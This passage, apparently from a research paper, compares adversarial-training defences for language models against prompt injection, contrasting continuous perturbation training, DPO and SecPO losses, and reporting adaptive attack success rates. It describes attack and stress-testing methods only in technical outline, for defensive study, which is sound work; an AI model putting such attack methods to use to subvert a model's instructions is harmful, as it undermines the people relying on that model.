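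The perturbation sets also differ. CAT moves every token of the request within a ball of stated radius, while Chen and colleagues leave the text unchanged and add new vectors with no stated radius. They restart their optimiser, AdamW, for each example, so its first step is close to an FGSM step of 0.0005, the learning rate. Ten steps move each number in the new vectors by about 0.005. The strength of these perturbations is hard to compare with that of CAT's because there is no common measure of size.

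Chen and colleagues' negative result may also partly reflect their training objective, since they tried continuous perturbations only with DPO. CAT includes ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness, but the DPO loss has no separate term for them. DPO also keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on injected inputs, where the original model is insecure. Chen and colleagues' own loss, SecPO, instead compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on clean inputs. With training on searched text, replacing DPO with SecPO reduced the success rates of the three adaptive attacks from 23.5–31.9% to 7.0–12.3%. CAPO similarly gives the original model the unperturbed request, because Xhonneux and colleagues found training unstable otherwise.
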